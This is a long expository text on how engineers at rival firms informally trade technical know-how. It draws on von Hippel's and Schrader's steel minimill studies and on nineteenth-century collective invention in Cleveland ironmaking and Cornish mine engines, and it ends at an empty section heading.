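# Informal know-how trading and face-to-face knowledge spillovers among engineers

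## How technical knowledge passes between rival firms

Informal know-how trading is the exchange of technical help between engineers at different firms, often competitors, without a contract or payment. An engineer with a difficult problem phones an acquaintance at a rival firm, who explains how his own firm dealt with it, and both understand that the favour will be returned one day. Researchers in economics and management have studied the practice since the 1980s as part of their work on how technical knowledge moves between firms. The English economist Alfred Marshall described such knowledge as being "in the air", and later economists use the term "knowledge spillover" for any benefit that one firm gets from another's research without fully paying for it.

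Economists are ambivalent about spillovers because knowledge that spreads is useful to more people, including those who would improve it, but a firm that cannot keep its findings to itself has less reason to pay for research. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) give the example of the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, where each advance built on earlier ones so quickly that strong legal protection might have prevented that progress.

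### Know-how and why so little of it is in print

Know-how is practical technical skill or knowledge held by the people who do the work, such as the engineers who develop a firm's products and run its processes. Eric von Hippel observes in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) that most of it is too specialised for anyone to have published. An engineer who lacks a piece of know-how must therefore usually work it out, which takes time and money, or ask somebody who knows. The people most likely to know are those who make similar products on similar machines, and many of them work for competitors.

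Some know-how stays out of print because nobody can put it fully into words. People learn this tacit knowledge through demonstration, conversation or practice. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose work in the 1950s gave the idea its name, later wrote that we can know more than we can tell. In kneading dough, for example, a recipe gives the quantities and the time, but a baker learns the rest by doing it. Industrial processes also combine explicit and tacit knowledge. An engineer can give a mould's temperature over the telephone, but may have to stand beside the machine to teach someone what a good casting looks like as it comes out.

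Firms could write down other know-how, but they prefer to keep it secret. Levin and colleagues surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business in American manufacturing, who rated from 1 to 7 how well various methods protect the advantage a firm gets from new technology. For production processes, secrecy scored 4.31 and patents 3.52. For products the order was reversed, with patents at 4.33 and secrecy at 3.57. This is probably because firms want customers to see their products, whereas they can keep a process inside the factory, and a patent would tell rivals that it exists. A head start on competitors scored higher than both methods, at 5.11 for processes and 5.41 for products. These ratings are opinions on a scale with no fixed reference point, from firms large enough to have publicly traded securities, but the pattern held when Levin and colleagues averaged by industry instead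 of by respondent.

Unpublished know-how can make copying expensive. Economist Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. For the 14 products that no one had yet imitated, these figures are the innovating firm's estimates. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. In a substantial share of those cases, the innovator had a technical edge that its patents did not disclose, often know-how from long experience with related products.

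### Rent and trade secrets

Von Hippel reports a case in which process engineers at a maker of waferboard, a wood panel somewhat like plywood, had a production machine that kept jamming. Competitors had faced the same problem and had found by experiment how to prevent it by regulating the moisture in the wood. When the engineers asked for the solution, the competitors shared it.

Suppose clearing jams costs a mill $300,000 a year, and only one mill learns how to prevent them. Its costs fall by $300,000 while the price of waferboard stays the same. The gain is a rent, the extra profit a firm earns from knowing something. If a second mill learns the method, the first still saves $300,000, but the second, with its lower costs, may cut its price and win customers. Suppose the first mill loses $50,000 a year in profit that way. Then $50,000 of its original rent depended on keeping the method secret,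 and the other $250,000 did not. Von Hippel divides rents this way, and his explanation of why rivals help each other depends on the relative size of the two parts.

The mill's managers might also call the moisture setting a trade secret. Under American law, information is a trade secret only if competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out, it has economic value because they do not know it, and its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect it. On the strict reading in Stoel Rives' *Trade Secrets Challenges for Patent Prosecutors and Litigators*, a law firm's guide, information loses its status once a competitor knows it, whether or not the public does. The moisture setting was then probably no longer a trade secret by the time several mills had worked it out. Much of what engineers tell one another must likewise be proprietary, in that a firm paid to develop it and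 does not publish it, without being something a court would protect.

### The routes to a rival

Know-how can reach a competitor through talk between engineers, plant visits, shared suppliers and customers, conferences, job moves, publication and patents, reverse engineering, and theft. Several of these channels lead to others. For example, engineers who meet at a conference judge each other's competence and note who is worth calling. The useful conversation may come a year later and have nothing to do with the papers they heard.

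Visitors to a factory can learn things that a conversation leaves out, because they see the equipment working. In a study that von Hippel summarises, Thomas J. Allen and colleagues traced the most significant recent change in product or process at 102 Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms. About 23 per cent of the important information behind those changes came through personal contact with other firms in the same industry. Typically, a manager went to a trade show abroad, accepted an invitation to look round a plant, and came home with a manufacturing technique. Firms in different countries may not have competed for the same customers, so the figure is only a rough guide to what direct rivals would show one another.

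Suppliers and customers are harder to keep out than rivals. Equipment makers come to sell, repair and advise. They quickly notice modified machines, and they also visit other plants in the industry. Customers ask for tours to check quality. Outside consultants may also carry information out of a firm. In a survey of Belgian firms, each additional consultant working on a firm's premises was associated with an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in the chance that the firm reported a leak of its research decisions (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021, *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*).

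Engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including tacit knowledge that documents don't capture. Their former employers can discourage its use by suing over patents. In the US semiconductor industry, Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) found that less knowledge passed to an inventor's new employer when the old one had a record of suing over its patents, especially when the new employer was a start-up.

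Patents pass on less knowledge than their purpose would suggest. The law requires inventors to disclose their inventions, but Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found no significant link between a firm's patents per employee and the leaks it reported. Firms choose what to disclose. In Mansfield's imitation study, patenting two of the unpatented products would have made them cheaper and quicker to copy, because the innovator would have had to reveal some of the essential information it was keeping secret.

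Reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it, is lawful. The law firm Finnegan gives it as the standard example of a "proper means" of learning a competitor's secret. Theft is unlawful, but lawyers may dispute whether a particular transfer was lawful, as in the self-driving car company Waymo's lawsuit against Uber over laser-sensing technology.

The following chapters cover how technical knowledge passes between rival firms through conversation, visits, conferences and job moves, as well as the unusual cases in which competing firms deliberately published their results. They discuss patents mainly because researchers use them to trace where knowledge went. They leave out reverse engineering and theft, since neither requires anyone at the firm that developed the know-how to agree to share it.

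### Leakage and trading

In the waferboard example, which uses invented figures, explaining the moisture method by telephone costs the first mill $50,000 a year. If the first mill never gets anything back, the call was leakage, meaning that knowledge reached another firm without any return to the firm that produced it. If the second mill's engineer later explains how to make a set of rollers last longer, and that saves the first mill $100,000 a year, the two calls together were a trade, and both mills are better off than if neither call had taken place. The same first call can therefore be leakage or part of a trade, depending on whether the first mill later gets something in return.

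A knowledge spillover benefits the firm that receives the knowledge, whether or not the firm that gave it gets anything in exchange. Know-how trading is the narrower practice in which employees of different firms informally exchange proprietary know-how and expect the favour to be returned. Nobody keeps accounts, and the return may be slow or never come, in which case the intended trade becomes a leak. An observer who recorded one conversation therefore often could not tell which of the two it was.

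There is a further complication in who gets the return. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, acknowledges that personal friendship may move an employee to disclose something against the employer's interest. Von Hippel adds that an engineer may help people at other firms partly to improve his own prospects of a job there. In such cases the engineer has traded and the employer may have suffered a leak. (Von Hippel thinks the interests often coincide all the same, since nobody wants to hire a person known for betraying the last employer.)

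Schrader concludes that a firm might well want both to prevent leaks of know-how and to support trading it. A rule against talking to competitors prevents leaks, but it also stops the firm's engineers from learning from those competitors.

Companies that build AI models face an especially acute choice about whether to let their engineers trade know-how with rivals. Part of what these companies know is algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of how to train or run a model better, and an engineer may be able to explain such an insight in a short conversation, without the rival having to copy a file or inspect a machine. Whether a lab gains by stopping these conversations depends on how much its own engineers learn in return.

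### How fast technology reaches rivals

In 1985 Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic evidence on how quickly industrial technology leaks out. He collected data from 100 American firms, which Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen describe as a random sample of companies with heavy research spending in thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about its nature and operation generally leaked out within about a year of its development. Competitors therefore usually knew about a project before it was finished if it took longer than 18 months.

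Firms cannot observe when a competitor learns something, so figures like these depend on what managers believe. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen repeated many of Mansfield's questions in a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders, in northern Belgium. Of 423 firms that did research, 65 per cent said that information about important research decisions had leaked to competitors. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether this had happened but struggled to say how long it had taken, even roughly, and only 82 firms in the survey gave a time. Their average was 14.9 months, in the middle of the range Mansfield found thirty years earlier, before the internet was widespread. But this average comes from a minority of a sample of mostly small firms, and the agreement may be partly luck.

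Citation data suggest that knowledge spreads more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the gap between a piece of work and later work that cites it. Between firms, the most common gap was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. This need not contradict Mansfield, because a citation appears only after the receiving firm has used the knowledge and written up the result, whereas he studied when rivals first had the information. His imitation study supports this distinction. Rivals soon know what a firm has made but must still spend about two-thirds as much as it did to match it, although part of that money goes on plant and marketing.

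Mansfield called the movement he had measured "leakage of information", and thought it one reason why many firms have difficulty profiting from their innovations. Von Hippel asked whether the speed might instead be a sign of trading on a massive scale. If so, the rapid spread would help firms profit from their know-how, because each would receive know-how in return. Mansfield's figures cannot settle the question because they measure how fast information left the firms, but not what the firms received.

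Von Hippel's account of know-how trading fits Mansfield's results on process details better than his results on development decisions. An engineer with a jammed machine wants to know how a rival's process works and can offer similar details in return. A decision to develop a new product bears directly on competition, and von Hippel says engineers refuse to share anything that seems vital to their firm's position. If news of such decisions also reaches rivals within 12 to 18 months, some of it probably leaks rather than being traded.

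The same dispute continues over patents. Fadeev's *Creative Construction* (2024) examines patent citations between publicly listed American companies, which economists commonly read as traces of involuntary spillover. It found that about 76 per cent came from the cited firm's business partners, such as suppliers, customers and research collaborators, and Fadeev concludes that firms mostly choose whom to tell. That is a serious objection to treating every flow of knowledge as a loss, but a supplier is usually not a rival, and a telephone call about wood moisture produces no patent. To tell trading from leakage between competitors, a researcher has to ask engineers who called, whether they helped, and what they later got in return. Von Hippel and Schrader did this at American minimills, which make steel from scrap.

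## Steel minimill engineers who helped their competitors

Minimill workers melt scrap in an electric arc furnace, adjust the chemistry of the liquid metal, cast it into long solid billets, and roll the billets into products such as wire rod and reinforcing bar for concrete. In the mid-1980s about 40 American companies ran some 60 of these plants. The minimills' costs were so low that they had driven the integrated steelmakers, which start from iron ore, out of the market for many basic products.

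Wire rod differs little from mill to mill, so mills had to watch their costs. According to figures von Hippel cites, a ton cost about $284 to make in 1981, including $93 for scrap, $60 for labour and $45 for energy. Most mills looked for savings in small refinements to their equipment. One firm, for example, was testing a flatter furnace roof because it expected the extra clearance to speed up loading. Such refinements added up. Schrader quotes figures showing that between 1975 and 1985 the time from one furnace load to the next fell by 70 per cent and labour hours per ton fell by 47 per cent, although the basic technology stayed the same.

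The early minimills of the late 1950s and 1960s seldom competed with one another, because the cost of transporting steel limited each one to customers in its own region. By the 1980s minimills were larger and more numerous, and neighbouring mills competed for the same customers. An engineer who helped another minimill might therefore be helping a direct rival.

### Interviews at eleven firms

In *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, von Hippel (1986) drew his sample from a list of 45 American firms with minimill plants, published in the trade journal *Iron and Steel Engineer*. He took the four firms with the largest melting capacity (Nucor, Chaparral, Florida Steel and North Star) and chose six smaller ones at random. He also asked each firm whether it knew of any other that behaved differently. Interviewees named Quanex, a Houston company not on the list, and he added it as the eleventh.

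He interviewed plant managers and others who knew the manufacturing process directly, mostly by telephone. He asked whether the firm had developed know-how that would interest competitors, and what it was worth. He then asked whether the firm traded such know-how with competitors, which ones, and what it held back and why. When a firm claimed a well-known innovation, he checked by asking people at other firms who had developed it. He had no similar check on what people told him about trading, but he trusted it because managers at ten firms had separately described very similar behaviour in detail.

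All ten firms other than Quanex said they routinely traded proprietary know-how. Sometimes a mill even trained a competitor's workers free of charge, or sent its own people to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel calculated that if only half of all minimills traded, the chance of finding so many traders would be below 1 in 100. This slightly overstates the evidence, because he chose the four largest firms for their size rather than at random. If half of the smaller firms traded, the chance that six drawn at random would all do so is 1 in 64. Six out of six is also consistent with a true share of only about 60 per cent, so the interviews show that trading was common among minimills, but not that it was universal.

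Von Hippel's study does not show how much of the know-how trading was between direct competitors. Some interviewees said they traded with rival plants. Others said they tried to avoid giving know-how directly to rivals, but knew that a friendly firm might pass it on. Von Hippel does not count the firms in each group, and he offered the study as evidence that the practice exists.

### From the phone call to the favour in return

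Schrader describes a medium-sized minimill that ran into technical trouble while starting up a new continuous caster, the machine that turns liquid steel into billets. The superintendent in charge phoned a man at a directly competing firm that used the same equipment. The two knew each other because they often met at meetings of the Association of Iron and Steel Engineers.

The engineer at the competing firm had to decide whether answering would hurt his employer. Von Hippel found that engineers in this position also consider whether the caller is likely to be useful to them later. They judge this partly from the call, since a caller who asks subtle questions probably knows things worth hearing. In this case the competitor explained what to do, and the superintendent's mill soon solved the problem. A caller can usually tell within days whether advice was good, because he tries it at once.

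The superintendent now owed the competitor a favour. Months later, the competitor might ask him for help with a problem of his own or refer somebody else to him. Neither man needed permission for the call. Senior managers at the mills knew about the trading, approved of it and set general guidelines, but left individual decisions to the engineers.

Managers made clear that they expected something in return. An interviewee at Bayou Steel said that the amount exchanged "depends on what the other guy knows". Chaparral let other firms into its plant only if they let Chaparral into theirs. Most managers could also say which kinds of firm they dealt with and why a given firm would or would not have anything to offer. This is the best evidence in the interviews that the mills were trading know-how and not merely leaking it, though the managers were describing their own judgement and may have presented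 it favourably.

### The $140 rolling method and Quanex

Know-how can only be traded if its owner could have kept it secret. Some of what the mills knew was hard to hide, because equipment suppliers and customers saw it on their visits. But one generally open firm kept a minor rolling innovation secret for several years. It was the only minimill able to roll a shape that some customers wanted, and it reported earning an extra $140 a ton, about half the cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod at the time.

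The firm apparently lost this advantage when its production people explained the method to a competitor at a meeting of the Bar Mill Association. Its sales department was furious, believing that engineering had "simply" given the method away. Von Hippel treats the episode as the kind of individual error that evens out over many exchanges. That may be right for savings of a few cents a ton, but a firm would need a great many of those to make up for $140. The engineers may also have found it hard to see what the method was worth, because the sales department dealt with the customers who paid the premium.

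Quanex, by contrast, did not trade know-how or allow plant visits, and it believed that this protected what it knew. It gave von Hippel two reasons. It felt it had nothing to learn from rival firms, which some other interviewees disputed. It also said it was not really a minimill company. Although its process was similar to a minimill's, it made speciality steels and saw its competitors as other speciality producers, such as Timken, among whom secrecy was normal.

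If the second reason is true, then two groups of firms with very similar processes had opposite habits, and comparing them might show what makes trading worthwhile. Von Hippel noted this opportunity but did not pursue it. Schrader's later survey covered speciality steelmakers and minimills together. Most of the managers who replied had helped someone at another firm, which is hard to reconcile with strict secrecy across speciality steel. However, he does not report the two groups separately.

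### Schrader's survey of requests granted and refused

In August 1987 Schrader sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at 127 speciality steel and minimill companies. He used a trade directory to choose people such as plant managers, chief engineers and melting shop superintendents. He left out top managers because 44 earlier interviews had suggested that they rarely exchanged technical information, though they often swapped views on the market. Of the 448 managers he reached, 294 (65.6 per cent) from 103 companies returned usable replies.

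Schrader asked each manager about one particular event because people tend to make their habits sound more sensible than they are when they describe them in general. In the questionnaire, he asked half of the managers to recall the last time in the past year that they had given technical information to someone at another steel firm who requested it. He asked the other half about the last time they had refused such a request. Both groups rated the person asking, that person's firm and the information on the same scales, mostly from 1 to 7, so that he could compare the two sets of cases.

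Forty-four managers had received no requests that year, 43 who were asked about a refusal had never refused, and three who were asked about helping had never helped. That left 119 requests granted and 85 refused. Refusing was common. Of the 128 managers who had received requests and were asked about a refusal, 85, or about two-thirds, had turned somebody down during the year. But refusals made up 42 per cent of the cases because Schrader deliberately looked for them, so that figure is not the share of all requests that managers refused.

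Helping was even more common. Eighty-five per cent of respondents had received at least one request in the past year, and 19 per cent had received ten or more. Eighty-three per cent had given information at least once. On average, respondents rated colleagues at other steel firms as at least as important a source of technical information as conferences, journals, suppliers or customers. Only colleagues within their own firm scored significantly higher.

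In 35 of the 119 cases where managers gave information (29.4 per cent), the recipient was a likely competitor. Schrader inferred which firms were competitors because, in trials, managers had been much less willing to accept a questionnaire that asked directly. He counted two firms as competitors if they sold similar products to the same group of customers. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but a substantial minority of the help went to firms that could have used it to take business from the giver.

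### What made a manager say yes

Schrader then used probit analysis, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each feature of a request was related to the chance that it was granted, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the request | Link with a yes |
|---|---|
| Helping would make the caller readier to help in return | More likely; the strongest link |
| The caller and the caller's firm were technically strong | More likely |
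| The caller could have found the answer elsewhere | More likely |
| The information concerned something on which mills competed little, such as maintenance or safety | More likely, but clear only after Schrader estimated some missing answers |
| The two firms were likely competitors | Less likely |
| The information was important to the manager's own firm | Less likely |
| The information was important to the caller | No clear direct link |
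| The manager and the caller were friends with a history of exchange | No clear link |

A careful employer would want its engineers to decide in roughly this way. One manager in the earlier interviews had found that a new kind of brick made furnace linings last longer, and he told colleagues at other firms because he expected the brick's manufacturer to tell them anyway. Schrader also argues that in steel it was safer to share a way of cutting costs than a way of improving quality. Mills competed on quality and set prices with little regard to the cost of an extra ton, so a rival that saved a little money on lubricating its bearings would probably keep the savings as profit. But a rival that learned how to prevent a flaw in the finished steel could win customers.

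In 72.6 per cent of the cases where managers helped, they expected helping to improve their chances of getting information from the caller later. When the information mattered a great deal to the caller, about 70 per cent rated this expectation at one of the two highest points on the scale, compared with 48 per cent when it mattered less. A single favour also made less difference between people who had known each other for a long time.

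The comparison with refusals is weaker than it looks, however, because the two groups answered slightly different questions. Managers who had helped said how much they expected to gain by it, while managers who had refused said how much they expected to lose, and only 32 per cent of those who refused expected to lose anything. They may have preferred to think that refusing a colleague did no harm. All the managers answered after the event, so those who had given something away may have remembered it as less important than it was.

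The result on friendship is surprising, since many of the managers Schrader interviewed described the people they exchanged information with as good acquaintances or friends. His explanation is that friendship affects who asks. Asking a friend is less awkward than asking a stranger, so most requests come from people the manager already knows, and the manager then decides on other grounds. A survey of requests cannot show how many calls were never made because the engineer knew nobody at the right firm. Managers also left at least one question unanswered in 38 of the 85 descriptions of refusals, compared with 21 of the 119 descriptions of help. If that is because they knew the callers they refused less well, personal acquaintance may matter more than the analysis suggests.

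### The rule against passing information on

When an engineer helps a firm in another region, that firm may pass the information to one of the engineer's local competitors. Managers told Schrader about a norm that limited this risk. A firm that received know-how from another firm was not supposed to pass it to a third, but it could tell the third firm whom to ask.

The norm against passing on another firm's know-how lets the engineer who owns it decide each time whether to share it, and a third firm that receives it will owe the favour to him rather than to a go-between. Without the norm, engineers would be tempted to pass know-how on because, as von Hippel points out, a firm that receives it does not care who developed it. An engineer could then offer one mill's discoveries to another in return for something new.

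The mills had no contracts to enforce the norm, but an engineer who broke it risked several relationships, because news of uncooperative behaviour travelled fast in the industry. Emmanuelle Fauchart and von Hippel, in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* (2008), later found something comparable among accomplished French chefs. The law does little to protect recipes, so the chefs enforce shared norms about how colleagues may use them.

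It is less clear how well the steel norm worked. Schrader learned of it from interviews, calls that evidence anecdotal, and did not measure in the survey how often people followed the norm. The managers who told von Hippel they could not control what their contacts passed on clearly did not rely on the norm completely.

### Other countries and other industries

Sattler and Schrader (1998), in *Informal Cooperation in the US and Germany*, compared 438 managers at American and German steel companies. German business has a reputation for being more cooperative, and the German managers did talk to colleagues at other firms more often, but the information they exchanged was less important to the firms that received it. Other things being equal, German managers were more likely than American managers to withhold, rather than offer, information that mattered a great deal to the other firm. In the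 published version, *Informal cooperation in the US and Germany*, Sattler, Schrader and Lüthje (2003) treat this as evidence against the simple view that German firms cooperate more. The result also shows that counting conversations can be a misleading measure of trading, since the Germans would have ranked as the more active traders. Schrader (1995), in *Gaining advantage by 'leaking' information*, concludes that managers in both countries tended to follow the rules that make trading worthwhile, but that the Americans traded more efficiently.

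The evidence is more limited outside steel. Schrader cites a 1989 master's thesis by Theofanis Gavrilis, a pilot study of aerospace, which found patterns similar to those in steel. He had expected trading might work differently in industries where engineers often change jobs, because they have less reason to protect their current employer. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they traded freely, except when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract.

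In preliminary interviews, von Hippel and his students found that know-how trading seemed widespread among aerospace firms and waferboard mills, but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metals and producers of klenow, a biological enzyme. In some of the industries where engineers did trade, they did so semi-secretly, and senior managers did not necessarily know or approve. Trading among steel minimills was unusually open, which may partly explain why engineers' decisions matched their employers' interests so well.

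### Oil scouts and the attempt to manage trading

Many managers would rather not leave such decisions to individual engineers. Von Hippel and Schrader (1996) note in *"Managed" informal information trading* that these managers fear losses from trading that nobody supervises or documents. The $140 rolling method is an example of what they fear. The oil industry's alternative was to give the job to specialists.

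An oil scout gathers information about what other companies are drilling and finding. According to Melvin's *The Oil Detectives*, early scouts roamed the oil fields with a telescope and a notepad and worked out how deep a rival's well had gone by counting the lengths of pipe. American scouts formed an association in 1924, and scouts now exchange news of their companies' recent activity at arranged meetings under a code of ethics.

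In *Trading and revealing information*, von Hippel quotes part of the code that the Houston scouts' association had in 1988, which covers the problems that worry managers. A scout could represent only one company, had to report what he learned to his employer first, and could not give information away without the employer's consent. He also could not knowingly pass on anything false or doubtful. With one person handling the exchanges, a company could keep track of the favours it owed and was owed, and von Hippel suggests that specialists may also have had better contacts and been better traders.

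However, scouts exchanged things they could hand over without explanation, such as rock samples, seismic data and measurements from inside wells. Geologists still consulted one another directly about how to interpret the data. Von Hippel and Schrader conclude that the system gives firms some protection against employees' mistakes and abuses, but is unsuitable for know-how because it places a specialist trader between two experts. A scout could not have helped the superintendent with his caster, because that required asking the right questions about the machine and understanding the answers.

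### Whether trading made the mills more successful

Schrader also examined whether firms that traded did better. He asked managers how much their firm took part in informal exchange, and had them rate its economic performance against the industry average on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 at firms that took part and 4.7 at firms that did not. Across the sample, the correlation between taking part and performance was 0.19.

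A correlation of 0.19 is unlikely to be due to chance with this many replies, but it means that differences in how much firms traded account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the performance ratings. The ratings are also opinions, which Schrader used because several of the firms did not publish their finances. Colleagues at the same firm tended to agree, but managers may have flattered their own companies, since even those at firms that did not trade rated theirs above the midpoint of the scale. The same person also rated both trading and performance, so a manager who felt good about the company may have scored it highly on both.

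Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Schrader argues that trading probably improved performance, because managers made their decisions with the firm's interests in mind. But his own analysis suggests that performance may have affected trading. Managers were more willing to help callers whose firms they saw as successful and technically advanced, so a successful mill would have got answers more easily and traded more. Both could be true, and a survey taken at a single time is not enough to distinguish them. A researcher would need to follow the same mills over several years and use their actual costs.

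Trading may have helped these mills, but they were well suited to it. Their progress came from many small improvements that other competent engineers could have worked out, and few of these were worth the cost of a formal licence. One exception was Nucor's project to cast thin slabs of steel, on which it was spending millions of dollars and which von Hippel thought might double the market open to minimills. Nucor traded know-how but tried to keep some control over its process innovations. The mills also faced common competitors. Several managers told Schrader that competition from abroad and from outside the traditional industry had made firms much more willing to help one another, because they had to keep improving and make use of what others already knew.

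## Nineteenth-century ironmasters and mine engineers who published their results

Know-how traders such as the minimill engineers shared information only with people they chose, and they expected the favour back. In some nineteenth-century industries, competing firms instead published their technical results for anyone to use and improve, including people who might set up in competition with them. The economic historian Robert Allen (1983) named this practice "collective invention" in a paper of the same title.

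An engineer who trades know-how knows who owes him a favour, but when a firm publishes its results, no particular rival owes it anything, and some of the rivals it helps may never publish anything themselves. Cheaper production throughout the industry also lowers the price of what the firm sells. In a passage that von Hippel quotes, Allen called it "extremely puzzling" that firms would tell potential entrants about their designs and costs.

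### Taller furnaces and hotter air in Cleveland

Allen's case is the Cleveland district of north-east England between 1850 and 1875. In 1850 the ironmaster John Vaughan and his geologist found iron ore near Eston. Co-Curate's *Bolckow, Vaughan & Co. Ltd* says his firm built the first blast furnace on Teesside in 1851. Grace's Guide's *1866 Cleveland Blast Furnaces* lists more than a dozen firms with furnaces there.

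A blast furnace is a tall stack that workers fill from the top with ore, coke and limestone while hot air blows in near the bottom. Nuvolari, in *Collective Inventions*, summarises Allen's finding that Cleveland's builders raised furnace heights from 50 to 80 feet and blast temperatures from 600°F to 1,400°F (roughly 315°C to 760°C). The furnaces needed much less fuel as a result. The district made 275,000 tons of iron in 1854, about 9 per cent of British output, and 2 million tons in 1873, about 30 per cent. Rich local ore would have drawn ironmasters in any case, so better furnaces probably account for only part of this growth.

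No one had a theory that could predict how a new furnace would perform. The only way to find out whether 70 feet was better than 60 was to build a 70-foot furnace, which was expensive and might cost more to run. Firms had no research budgets and tried ideas only when they needed a new furnace anyway. Suppose each of fifteen firms built one every five years. A firm that relied on its own experience would learn from two trials in a decade, but one that knew everybody's results would learn from thirty. It could copy the best design so far or go a little further at its own risk.

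The ironmasters shared their designs and results in conversation, on plant visits, and in papers to engineering societies and technical journals. They generally did not patent them. In 1871 the French ironmaster Eugène Schneider told a parliamentary committee on patents that Middlesbrough, the district's main town, owed its rapid progress to this openness. He said firms there told neighbours and visiting strangers alike, "This is what succeeds with us". Schneider had seen this for himself, but he was contrasting Middlesbrough with places that relied on secrecy and patents, so he may have made it sound more open than it was.

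### Monthly engine reports in Cornwall

Cornwall's copper and tin mines were prone to flooding, and the steam engines that pumped them out burned coal shipped from Wales at great expense. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that used far less coal than Thomas Newcomen's earlier design. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what it saved on fuel. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how the mines came to resent both the charge and the patent. Parliament had extended the patent to 1800, and Boulton and Watt used it to stop local engineers from developing their own improvements. Cornish orders to the partners ceased when it expired.

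For about ten years the mines saved the royalties and neglected their engines. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers, known as captains, started a monthly report on the pumping engines in the county. Joel Lean, a respected captain, compiled it, and after his death his sons carried on *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which lasted until 1904. It gave each engine's main technical features, how the mine operated it, and how well it performed. The captains wanted engineers to see which designs worked best and to compete with one another.

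Mine engineers measured an engine's performance by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. An engine with a duty of 50 million could lift 500,000 pounds of water 100 feet on one bushel. Doubling the duty halved the coal needed for the same pumping.

| Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engine as improved by John Smeaton, early 1770s | 7 to 10 |
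| Watt engine, early version | 18 |
| Watt engine, fully developed | 26 |
| Cornish engines, average, about 1821 | 28 |
| Cornish engines, average, by 1844 | over 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1821 | 47 |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | over 100 |

The Cornish figures come from the engineer William Pole, who wrote that the improvements had been so small and gradual that it was difficult to say who had made them. The reports were only one reason for the rise. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine, which he left unpatented for others to copy, and later Cornish designs were based on it. Mining was also expanding, so engineers had many new engines to experiment on.

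Anyone could read the reports, but engineers in Cornwall could also go and look at the engines. Many engineers elsewhere in Britain did not believe the published figures. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, quotes one who argued in 1838 that the Cornish results exceeded the limits nature had set for steam, and another who called them "gross exaggerations" a year later. Cornish engineers did have a motive to overstate their results, because a high duty brought them work. But the argument about natural limits relied on the caloric theory of heat, which physicists later abandoned. Outside Cornwall, Watt's low-pressure engine remained the usual choice until at least the late 1840s.

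### American Bessemer steel

Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* treats the early mass production of steel in the United States, from 1866 to 1885, as another example. The mills used Henry Bessemer's process, which turns molten iron into steel by blowing air through it, and sold most of their steel as railway rails.

Unlike the Cornish engineers, the American steel mills shared their knowledge under a patent licence. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain that rival patent owners pooled their patents in 1866 and licensed other firms for $5,000 plus about $5 a ton, when a mill cost $80,000 to $200,000 to build. A licensee received plans for a plant, could send two people to train at the pool's works in Troy, New York, and had to open its own plant to the pool. The leading engineers met often, "as a band of loving brothers", as one of them,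 John Fritz, remembered. Alexander Holley, who designed most of the early mills, also wrote 15 to 20 technical reports for licensees. Between 1867 and 1877 the price of a ton of steel rail, less the cost of the pig iron in it, fell from $122 to $27.

This arrangement lies between collective invention and know-how trading. Holley's reports went to licensees, who had agreed in return to show the pool what they were doing. But the licence was cheap enough that newcomers could join, and several of the engineers also published papers in the transactions of their professional institute.

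### Reputation, secrecy and ownership

Engineers had some reasons of their own to publish. Cleveland firms hired consulting engineers who moved from one firm to the next, and an engineer whose furnace did well wanted future clients to hear about it. *Collective invention* adds that managers had professional ambitions, and that firms competed to have the biggest furnace or the highest output, which gave them a reason to make their results public. Cornish mines also hired their engineers job by job. John Taylor, a leading mine owner, wrote in 1830 that the people who improved the engines had made no money from it and should at least have the credit.

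Reputation explains why engineers wanted to publish, but not why their employers agreed. In Cornwall the mine managers started the reports, so they must have expected the mines to benefit.

Allen suggested that firms may have had no secrets worth protecting. Small changes to a furnace were not novel enough to patent, and consultants and poorly paid workers who were open to bribes knew the details, so a firm would lose little by publishing what its rivals would soon learn anyway. This is convincing for Cleveland but less so for the other two cases. The American steelmakers held patents and eventually used them to keep newcomers out. Cornish engineers could also have patented some of their work, but their customers' experience with Boulton and Watt had left patents with little value. Most mine owners waited for Arthur Woolf's engine patent to expire in 1818 before installing his engine, and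 he did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

Nuvolari supports this with Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents, which fell from 9.4 per cent in 1698–1812 to 0.9 per cent in 1813–1852. The number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to 9, and the share dropped mainly because inventors elsewhere took out about eight times as many as before. It is still striking that patenting did not also grow in Cornwall, the county with the best pumping engines.

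Ownership was another reason for openness. Most Cleveland ironmasters also owned or leased local ore mines, and better furnaces made the ore more valuable. Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, lists this as one of three conditions that made openness possible, along with the engineers' need for a reputation and the lack of a theory of furnace design. Cornish investors typically bought shares in several mines to spread their risk, so an improvement that one mine copied from another could still benefit them.

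Publishing results is profitable only if the price of the product does not fall much as the district becomes more efficient. Allen thought Cleveland met this condition because it was only a small part of the world iron industry. Cornwall did not meet it in the same way, since it produced about two-thirds of the world's copper between 1801 and 1830. If cheaper pumping had led to much more copper, the price would have fallen. The county's limited number of workable deposits may have protected the Cornish owners from this.

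### Profits while the old technology sets the price

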